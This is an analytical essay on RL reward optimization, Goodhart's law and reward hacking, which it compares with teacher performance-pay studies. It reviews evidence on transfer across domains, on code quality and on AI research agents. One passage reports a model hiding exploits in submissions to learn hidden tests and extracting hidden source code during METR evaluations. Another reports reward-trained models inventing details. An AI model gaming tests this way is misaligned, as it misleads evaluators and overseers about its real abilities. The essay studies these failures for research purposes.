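Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if training maximizes average reward with no restriction, the model that scores best gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring answer. Milder forms of this collapse had already appeared in translation, summarization and story generation, where trained models became repetitive and less fluent.

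The usual remedy is to charge the model for drifting away from the pretrained model, $\pi_0$. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the answers the trained model writes, works out how much more probable each has become since pretraining, and averages the logarithms. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

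and the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats in a few lines, rewrites the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is a constant. The divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so nothing can beat $\pi^*$.

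Training multiplies each answer's probability under the pretrained model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. When $\beta$ is 0.5 and one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

In theory, if $R$ depends only on $m$, all answers with the same $m$ get the same factor. Training then changes how often the model produces each level of $m$, but not the distribution of the unmeasured quality $u$ at each level. Among programs that pass, for example, the proportions of readable and tangled code stay as pretraining left them, and the same is true of programs that fail.

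Suppose that across the pretrained model's answers, $m$ and $u$ each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Take $R = m$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Multiplying the bell curve for $m$ by the reward factor gives

$$e^{-m^2/2}\cdot e^{2m} \;\propto\; e^{-(m-2)^2/2}$$

which is the same bell curve moved up by 2. With normal distributions, an answer's expected $u$ is $\rho$ times its $m$, so the average of $u$ moves by $2\rho$.

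| Correlation of m and u | Change in average m | Change in average u | Answers above the old average on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2 | +1 | 84% |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | +2 | −0.6 | 27% |

The unmeasured quality falls behind the measured one in every row, but it gets worse only in the bottom row. The pattern in the top row is probably common, because people who get a calculation right also tend to explain it better, and models learn to imitate people in pretraining. The bottom row is also easy to imagine, since a program that handles every odd case in the tests may be longer and harder to follow than one that doesn't.

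The difference from the teacher is clearest if the developer finds a way to score $u$ as well. Take $\rho = 0$ and set $R = m + u$. Both averages now rise by 2, so $m$ rises as much as it did when it was rewarded alone. If a school adds a bonus for essays, a teacher with a full week has to take the time from other work. The model faces a similar tradeoff if the developer sets a fixed limit on drift instead of penalizing it. Raising the average of $m$ alone by 2 used 2 units of KL divergence, and under a cap of 2 units the two averages would rise by only 1.4 each.

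The example assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. In a real network, the same weights produce Python, legal advice and letters of condolence, and only experiments on transfer between domains can show how an update for one affects the others. The example also assumes that the correlation is the same at every score, although training searches for unusually high scores.

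### Goodhart's law

The problem that appears at high scores is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, have an example in which this happens even though the score is right on average at every level of quality. The score is true quality plus an error. For answers more than one standard deviation above or below average there is no error at all. For middling answers the error has a standard deviation of 2. A grader who always recognizes brilliance and rubbish and guesses about everything in between would behave roughly like this. Among ordinary answers the score is a decent guide, with a correlation of about 0.52 with quality. Applying the formula for the penalized optimum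 gives these averages:

| Penalty β | Average score | Average quality | Average quality if the correlation held throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.49 | 2.0 |

Weak training improves quality nearly as much as you would expect from the correlation between score and quality. Stronger training keeps raising the score but barely improves quality, because the highest scores go to middling answers that were overrated by chance.

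In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (October 2026) found something similar in real models. They trained small language models, of roughly 1 to 1.7 billion weights, against reward models of the same size, and tracked true quality with two much larger reward models that were not used in training. At each stage they measured the share of the gain in score that had no matching gain in true quality. In one run this share rose from 7 percent after 50 steps to 39 percent after 600. It would have stayed the same in the bell-curve example, so the link between score and quality was weakening during training. By the end, the share was between 41 and 66 percent in the four pairings of model and reward model.

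True quality levelled off, then fell by at most a tenth of a standard deviation from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the drift penalty, and the drop was larger in an exploratory run with a looser penalty. The evidence is limited because the rewards were learned models of human preference, which are easier to exploit than a good set of unit tests, and because two models judged "true quality", though independent judge models agreed with them about 86 percent of the time.

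In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when a machine that pursues only some of the things a person cares about is bound to leave that person worse off than at the start. In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four draw on the same limited user attention, which the example models by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The designers can measure the first two, so they tell the system to maximize those.

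Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total value of 16. As the system moves attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. When diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the total is about 14, less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a fixed objective that omits something will eventually do unlimited harm if gains in one thing require losses in another, returns diminish, and the omitted things can fall far enough. They also prove that a designer who can replace the objective often enough, before the system moves too far, can keep making gains.

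The shared resource in this model is users' attention, which lies outside the system. The theorem describes what happens to content diversity in the world when a powerful system pursues revenue. It doesn't show whether the system gets worse at recommending diverse content.

A small reward for the wrong thing can also badly distort behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 theory paper, describes an agent that can collect a large reward at its real goal or a much smaller one at a stepping stone on the way. After reaching the goal, the agent goes a long time without reward, so an agent that maximizes average reward stays at the stepping stone forever. The Afghan school buildings were a similar stepping stone, and the military got credit for each one.

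Kwa and colleagues mainly study a more extreme failure, which depends on how often the reward makes very large errors. For example, a pretrained model might write an answer that earns a false reward of 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A trained model that writes it once in a thousand attempts gains one point of average reward for about 0.013 units of drift, compared with half a unit in the bell-curve example. If errors this large are common enough, meaning their distribution is heavy-tailed, a model can earn unlimited reward with hardly any drift and no gain in real quality, so the penalty doesn't prevent the failure. If large errors are very rare and errors are unrelated to quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to better and better work.

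They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and mostly found none, though they note that errors in practice probably depend on quality. A reward of 1 or 0 can't have heavy tails, since no answer can earn more than 1. This failure would therefore threaten a model trained on something like trading profit more than one trained on unit tests.

### Reward hacking

Pass-or-fail checks are still open to reward hacking, where a model passes the check without doing the task it measures. People do this too. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a ninth-grade teacher giving her geography students the answers to a state test so that her own rating would improve.

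The formula for the optimum shows when a model is most likely to do this. Suppose the pretrained model solves a hard exercise honestly once in 10,000 attempts and fools the tests once in 1,000. Both get a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of each passing attempt relative to a failing one by about 22,000. The trained model then fools the tests in 87 percent of its attempts, solves the exercise in 9 percent and fails in the rest. On an easy exercise that the pretrained model already solves honestly half the time, the trained model would use the same trick in only 0.2 percent of attempts.

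Training keeps the trick and the honest solution in their original proportions, and on hard exercises the trick was already more common. A trick that appears once in a thousand attempts may also never come up in real training. Developers who require an initial success rate of 2 or 3 percent avoid the worst of this problem, provided those early successes are honest.

In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) published a case in which cheating made a leading model almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR does this with more than 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any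 public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In some tasks the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
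| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. After it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the calculation above would predict cheating on roughly those tasks. But the post doesn't show that training on checkable rewards caused the cheating, and METR adds that the prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

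Coding is the standard example of a checkable domain, yet METR, an experienced evaluator with hidden tests, produced estimates more than twentyfold apart. If model cheating becomes harder to detect, developers may overestimate how good models are at checkable work. Models' competence would then be less concentrated in checkable domains than it appears, though even METR's lowest estimate is more than a working day.

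### Limited hours and missing signals

A teacher paid a bonus for test scores and a model trained on unit tests can both end up strong on what is checked and weaker on the rest. The teacher neglects class discussion because the bonus draws time away from it, but still knows how to lead one and can return to it if the school drops the bonus. The model is weak at the unchecked task because no training signal ever improved its performance there. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of weakening the incentive on the measured task therefore doesn't carry over. If a developer stopped rewarding correct code, the model would write worse code and its legal judgement would not improve.

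In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the multitask model to AI and prove that any optimized system will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation misses. They say no alignment researcher should find their assumptions deniable. One assumption is that the system has a fixed amount of effort to divide among all the qualities of its work, since computation is finite.

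Within a single task this is reasonable. A coding model with a limit on how much it can write may use most of it to get the tests to pass and leave little for documentation. This is much more doubtful over the course of training, because training changes the model's ability, while the teacher's bonus moves existing ability from one use to another. A model that has become better at code may pass the tests with less writing and have more room left for documentation.

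Wang and Huang also measure neglect against the allocation a perfectly informed designer would choose. A quality can fall short of that and still improve during training. Their theorem, like the bell-curve example, supports only the claim that a quality ends up lower than it could have been.

Wang and colleagues' experiment offers some direct evidence for the missing-signal account. One of their reward models gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. In 97 to 100 percent of tests, models trained against it invented details about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, up from 83 to 95 percent before training. Another reward model gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look things up, and models trained against it left 67 to 98 percent of plain factual questions unanswered.

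Both reward models gave about the same scores to answers that adopted a user's mistaken suggestion and answers that didn't. But the models' sycophancy, by contrast, hardly changed, staying within 9 percentage points of where it started in every case. The experiment covers a few behaviours in small models, but this is what one would expect if a quality gets worse only when the reward favours something that goes against it, not whenever the reward ignores it.

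The effect of a reward also depends on the starting point. Teachers on flat pay willingly do some unrewarded work, but a bonus for measured work can take up those hours. A pretrained model has unrewarded skills because it has already learned from human writing, and rewarding it for code doesn't, on its own, remove what it learned about poetry.

So the human precedent carries over in a weaker form. It predicts that a model's hard-to-check skills will lag behind its checkable ones, and that the gap will widen as developers train harder on checks. The hard-to-check skills will get worse in absolute terms only under further conditions, such as a negative correlation between the two kinds of quality, a fixed limit on drift or answer length, or damage through shared weights. In a system acting in the world, the competition for attention in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example would also make them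 worse. We can't work out from the mathematics how often these conditions hold, because the correlation and the effect of shared weights depend on the particular model.

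## Whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to others

The result of the bell-curve example depended on ρ, the assumed correlation between the quality a reward measures and the quality it doesn't. Experimenters can investigate this correlation by rewarding one thing and testing another. Economists did this with teachers long before AI researchers tried it with models.

### Teachers paid for test scores

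Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, offered bonuses to teachers in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They randomly assigned a representative sample of 300 schools to three equal groups. Teachers could earn bonuses individually in the first group and collectively with the rest of their school's staff in the second, while the third carried on as usual. The bonus depended on how much pupils improved on mathematics and language tests run by people from outside the school. The bonuses were small, averaging 3 percent of annual pay according to *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an early version of the study.

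After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead of the others in mathematics and 0.17 ahead in language. A lead of 0.27 moves an average pupil to about the 61st percentile. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on questions that required understanding as well as on routine ones, so drilling can't fully explain them. The pupils also did better in science and social studies, for which their teachers earned no bonus. Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Teacher Performance Pay in India* puts the gains across the four subjects at 6 to 13 percentile points. Children who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus finished 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.3 ahead in social studies.

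In the multitask model, skill carries over when work on each task helps with the other. For example, a child who reads better can also follow a social studies book.

A trial in western Kenya turned out differently. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a prize scheme in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100 that the education ministry had named as particularly in need of help. Teachers of grades 4 to 8 won goods based on their whole school's results in the annual district exams, and the formula penalized schools for pupils who didn't sit them (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*).

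Scores on the district exams rose, by about 0.14 standard deviations in the second year, but scores on exams with no prizes attached did not. A larger share of enrolled pupils took the exams, but the dropout rate did not fall. Teachers did not come to work more often or set more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. *Teacher Incentives*, an NBER digest of the research, reports that the gains disappeared after the scheme ended.

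The difference most likely comes from how the teachers used their extra effort. Practising for a particular exam mostly raises scores on that exam, while teaching a child to read raises scores on nearly every test. The Indian tests included questions that are harder to coach for, which may have pushed teachers towards ordinary teaching. The reward schemes also differed. A Kenyan teacher's prize depended on all of the school's classes, while the Indian trial tested both individual and shared bonuses. These worked equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses worked better in the second. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered.

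The American evidence covers far more pupils but is not an experiment. Each state tests nearly every pupil in reading and mathematics and judges schools by the results. The federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and schools have little to gain from a high score on it. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations in an average two-year period and NAEP scores by 0.014, so less than a quarter of the gain on state tests appeared on NAEP. Since 2015, state scores have risen by 0.041 while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.008. Two earlier studies, one of 26 states in the 2000s and one of four states in the 1990s, found a larger gap of about 0.08 in two years.

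Teaching to the test or cheating could produce this gap, but the state tests may also cover material that NAEP doesn't. Reardon and colleagues describe the gap without assigning it a cause. They also find that states with bigger gains on their own tests tend to have bigger gains on NAEP. The correlation is 0.47 for the whole period and 0.61 since 2015, and could be as high as 0.87 if the state tests contain more error than the main estimate allows for. State scores are therefore inflated on average but still informative, like the score in the bell-curve example with a moderate ρ.

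NAEP covers the same two subjects as the state tests, so a gap between them means that part of the rewarded gain was not general skill in reading or mathematics. The Indian science scores instead measure whether real skill in one subject carried over to another. Experiments on AI models have measured both.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a close equivalent of the Indian trial. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-weight model with no chat training, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and about 5,000 prompts in every run. They varied whether the prompts were competition mathematics, web questions (mostly in science and engineering) or open-ended chat requests. They also varied whether the reward came from a check of the final answer or from a reward model trained on people's preferences.

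The scores below are percentages. The two chat columns show how often a judge model preferred the trained model's reply to one from a fixed reference model, with one adjustment for length.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
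| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the code score by 24 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. This looks like a gain in general reasoning. On the mathematics test, reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 19.6 percent of answers. Better formatting can't explain that test's improvement, because too few answers had been lost to bad formatting.

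The last row makes it less likely that the model learned this reasoning from mathematics. Training on chat requests, with a reward model that was never given a correct answer, improved code as much as training on mathematics did, and improved mathematics nearly as much. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts produced most of that improvement. A short run of reinforcement learning on almost any subject may mainly bring out abilities that the model already had from pretraining. If so, the transfer from mathematics to code is real, but it doesn't show what a model would carry over from a much longer run on hard problems.

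Chat depended much more on the kind of training. The mathematics run gained 45 percent as much as the chat run on AlpacaEval and 71 percent as much on Arena-Hard. More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored about the same as the mathematics run, with 30.3 and 65.0 on the two tests. So ρ between getting mathematics right and writing a helpful reply was clearly positive, and chat quality rose although no reward measured it, but then levelled off. Yin and colleagues got the same pattern when they repeated the main runs on a model twice the size.

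Results on graduate science are harder to interpret. Training on mathematics did not change the score, and training on web questions with an answer check lowered it by 4.5 points. The test has only 198 questions, so the drop is about nine answers, which chance could easily produce.

The best evidence of harm comes from a run in which Yin and colleagues trained the model on chat and then on mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, so the mathematics stage undid part of what the chat stage had taught, presumably through the shared weights. However, its Arena-Hard score didn't fall, and AlpacaEval barely changed when the second stage used web questions instead. None of the runs penalized drift, and such a penalty might have limited the damage. Reversing the order kept the mathematics gains and added most of the chat gains, so developers can avoid some of the loss by training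 on checkable tasks before preferences.

Yin and colleagues' data on 90 competition problems also provide a limited test of whether training narrows a model to a few kinds of answer. If it does, the base model should catch up with the trained models when each gets many attempts at a problem. The trained models were still ahead at 32 attempts. This test doesn't measure whether the trained models' prose became more alike.

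One weakness of the chat results is that the judges were models, which may favor the same things as the reward model that trained the chat run. Gemini 3.8 Flash, used as a second judge, gave much lower scores throughout (21.9 against 8.9 on AlpacaEval for the chat and mathematics runs) but ranked the runs in the same order. The chat run also stayed ahead when Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting.

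A bigger limitation is that the experiment tested small models giving single replies to everyday requests. It provides evidence about the transfer of reasoning, but much less about judgement, such as deciding which question is worth asking or noticing that a plan has failed. To study judgement, researchers need longer tasks whose results can be evaluated by someone who knows the field.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

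Programming allows a comparison like the one between state tests and NAEP, because working programmers can review code that has already passed its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) starts from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject.

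METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without telling them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes. METR scaled the models' results by that figure, since reviewers judge even good code inconsistently. After the adjustment, the models' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

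Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which unit tests don't measure. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the intended problem. In those cases the tests missed mistakes they were supposed to catch, much as the tests in Zhang's three-test exercises did.

METR also converted both verdicts into time horizons:

| Model | Minutes, if tests decide | Minutes, if maintainers decide |
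|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Even so, GPT-5 did better than Claude Opus 4 on the tests but worse with the maintainers, and METR reports that its code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. Two models with similar scores on a check can therefore differ a good deal in qualities the check doesn't measure, which suggests that developers have some control over those qualities.

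METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their changes after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic tools. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests may be so strict that they reject acceptable code, because they were written to confirm one particular fix. METR checked a small sample and found that this had happened on one problem out of 27.

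The study also can't show that training on tests caused the gap, because a model trained only by imitation might write code that maintainers like even less. The newest model it tested came out in September 2025, so the figures describe models that developers have since replaced.

### Research questions without an answer key

Evidence on 2026 models comes from AI research, where some tasks have a number to improve and others have no agreed measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe experiments in which agents beat human experts at training a small language model as efficiently as possible, or at using a weak model to train a stronger one. In each experiment, the agent could use an automatic score to check whether a change helped. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents perform without such a score.

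The test used papers that two teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One studied the personas that language models can adopt, and the other looked for a way to detect when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's research question but not its findings. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors for experiments and access to the open web. The two teams then graded what it wrote as if they were reviewing for the conference.

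The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The only technical fault that needed human intervention was a bug in the software that ran the agent.

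Both papers were bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1. Both agents began with ambitious ideas, similar to the human teams' initial ideas, but dropped them after tests on small or hand-picked datasets. One had set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the paper it was shadowing, called this "highly non-scientific".

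The agents could also request reviews from other AI systems. When a reviewer challenged the basis of the work, they narrowed their claims and added caveats until the paper was at least honest, but kept the same design. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after its first ten hours, and both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The experiment's setup doesn't explain all of this. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But the experiment covered only two questions, and the graders might have been harsh because they knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions their own way. The human teams had also spent months on the work, while the agents had six days. A conference paper is a high standard for people too, and Kirgis and colleagues chose these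 two papers for their quality.

The comparison with score-driven research gives some support to the first claim, because the field is the same and the agents are of roughly the same generation. The agents beat experts when they had a score to improve, but did poorly when they had to decide what would count as an answer. However, open-ended research differs from score-driven research in more than checkability. It also takes longer and requires something new, and a mistake on the first day can spoil the remaining five days.

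Some of the failures weren't failures of judgement. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected before anyone read them. The agents had strict instructions about length, and a program could have counted the pages. Checkability doesn't explain that mistake, unless developers had rarely rewarded following instructions over several days.

### How uneven current models are

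As of mid-2026, the claim that AI agents' competence is concentrated in checkable domains holds up fairly well in programming and AI research, the two fields where researchers have looked closely. In both, models did much better on work that a program can score. Neither field is hard to check as a whole, so this is evidence that skill is uneven within a job. It doesn't show how a model's skill at coding compares with its skill at law or diplomacy.

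Models can fall well short even on tasks whose results are easy to check. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can complete tasks with a defined result by operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's best released model scored 72.6 percent, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can also improve without a rule-based check. The model in Yin and colleagues' chat run became much better at open-ended conversation because its developers trained it with a learned reward. Their results fit better with the claim that skill follows the training signal, whatever supplies it, than with the claim that skill depends on verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards are the easiest strong signal to get, so for now the two claims lead to much the same predictions. Those predictions will differ if developers find good signals for hard-to-check work.

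The evidence is less clear on whether the gap is growing, and METR's five models are too few to settle it. Test pass rates rose faster than maintainers' merge rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the trend reversed in one of the three projects and lost statistical significance when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* looked at the merge rates alone and asked whether the models had improved at all. The reasons for rejection suggest that they had. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and the step to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement in code quality.

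Newer figures for code quality come from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes its benchmark, which more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build and which scores quality as well as correctness. On the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 in October, according to *FrontierCode Main* on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The best models evidently still fall well short of writing code that maintainers would want. But the score combines hidden tests with quality, so it can't show how large the gap between the two is.

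What counts as "mergeable" can also vary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* merges every AI-written change to a one-person project and fixes problems later, which would be reckless in a large project. METR expects that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code. A gap measured against human acceptance could therefore close because the models improve or because people become less strict.

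Kirgis and colleagues found one reason to think the research gap could close quickly. The AI system that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same faults as the human experts did, although it buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If such a system can distinguish good research from bad, a developer could use its reviews as a reward, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses written criteria for other work without an answer key. The two papers can't settle this because both were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate.

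## Turning hard-to-check work into something that can be scored

Research would stop being hard to check if developers had a reliable AI reviewer, and so would any other field where someone can build a good grader. The forecast about checkable domains therefore depends on how much more work people can make checkable, something policy researchers have been trying to do for decades.

### An index for women's empowerment

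Some of the subjects that results-driven aid was expected to neglect are now measured. The World Bank has scored countries on corruption and the rule of law since the 1990s, largely by combining surveys with expert ratings. Many governments also ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. In March 2012, USAID and two research organizations launched the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index.

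The index covers production, resources, income, leadership and time use, and compares women with the men in their households, according to *The Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, an introduction by OPHI, the Oxford research centre that helped create it. CGIAR's *Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI)* notes that earlier surveys usually interviewed the head of the household, nearly always a man.

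IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025) defines the score as the share of women who count as disempowered multiplied by the average share of indicators on which those women fall short. If 60 percent are disempowered and they fall short on 40 percent of the indicators, the score is 0.24. If a programme cuts the average shortfall to 30 percent, the score falls to 0.18, even if all of those women still count as disempowered. The index can therefore reflect gradual progress that a yes-or-no measure would miss.

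*Power as agency* (O'Hara and Clement, 2018) uses survey results from Nepal to argue that such tools mostly assess visible forms of agency. A survey can more easily record who decides what to plant than whether a woman believes she has a right to decide. In *Adapting the women's empowerment in agriculture index to specific country context*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2022) had difficulty fitting the questionnaires to local farming in India. Changing the list of activities also meant changing how they built the index, which makes it harder to compare countries. *Hitting the target and missing the point?* (Tavenner and Crane, 2022) warns that projects can appear to meet their gender targets while undermining deeper change.

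A later version for individual projects covers some of what was missing. Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the project-level Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, added intrinsic agency, roughly a person's sense of her own rights and abilities, and collective agency, exercised in groups. This version came seven years after the first, which may be fast enough for an index that mostly monitors programmes, but a training run can find the gaps in a score within hours.

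### Why a task is hard to check

Work can be hard to check for several different reasons, and a better check helps with only some of them.

Some work can be checked, but checking it is expensive. The maintainers in METR's study could judge any pull request, but a developer can't pay them to read every attempt in a training run. Preparing a check in advance lowers the cost. Wei notes that checking code by reading it is tedious, but anyone can check it quickly once someone has written tests with good coverage. Preparation doesn't always remove the need to check by hand. If the task is to name a Dutch football player, a list of famous ones helps, but someone still has to look up the obscure answers.

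Other work, such as forecasting an election, is easy to check, but only later. A developer can store a model's predictions and score them when the results arrive, or test the model on past events that aren't in its training data. Both methods work best with many similar cases, where luck averages out, and help little with one-off decisions such as entering a new market.

Experts may also disagree about whether a short story is good or a budget is fair. A developer can still produce a score by averaging their opinions or choosing whose opinion counts, but the model then learns those experts' preferences.

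Sometimes the goal itself is unclear. A client who asks for a website that "feels more trustworthy" may only find out what that means by looking at drafts, so nobody can write the check beforehand. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on testing AI, argues that long software projects contain a lot of such work and that existing evaluations include too little of it.

Errors that graders share are worse than random ones, because averaging a hundred graders removes only the random ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, consists of tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about experimental work, which people have a good record of judging, than about conceptual work, where the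 main check is that "humans think about it".

Some checks are also too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of testing a method for controlling a very powerful AI by building that AI and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe. A developer could instead reward research that human evaluators judge to be good, but then the model would learn to produce research that looks good to them.

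### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Rubrics mainly address the cost of checking. Experts or a model write a list of criteria for each question before training starts. During training, a judge model marks which criteria an answer meets, and a formula turns the marks into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of a criterion, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets it and 0 if not. The algorithm then compares the rewards of a group of answers and updates the model, as it does with unit tests. A unit test is a rubric with one item, while a longer rubric gives partial credit, so the model can learn from an answer that is only partly right.

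One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* is how much sodium bicarbonate, which neutralizes acid, a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. The table scores three invented answers using that question's criteria and the weights from the experiment. The first is short and correct. The second explains everything but never gives a dose. The third gives the right dose after several pages of background, then cites a study that doesn't exist and recommends a risky test the patient doesn't need.

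| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct | No dose | Long, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why doctors give only part at first | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows the arithmetic | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the acid measurement | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
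| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.81** | **0.81** | **1.00** |

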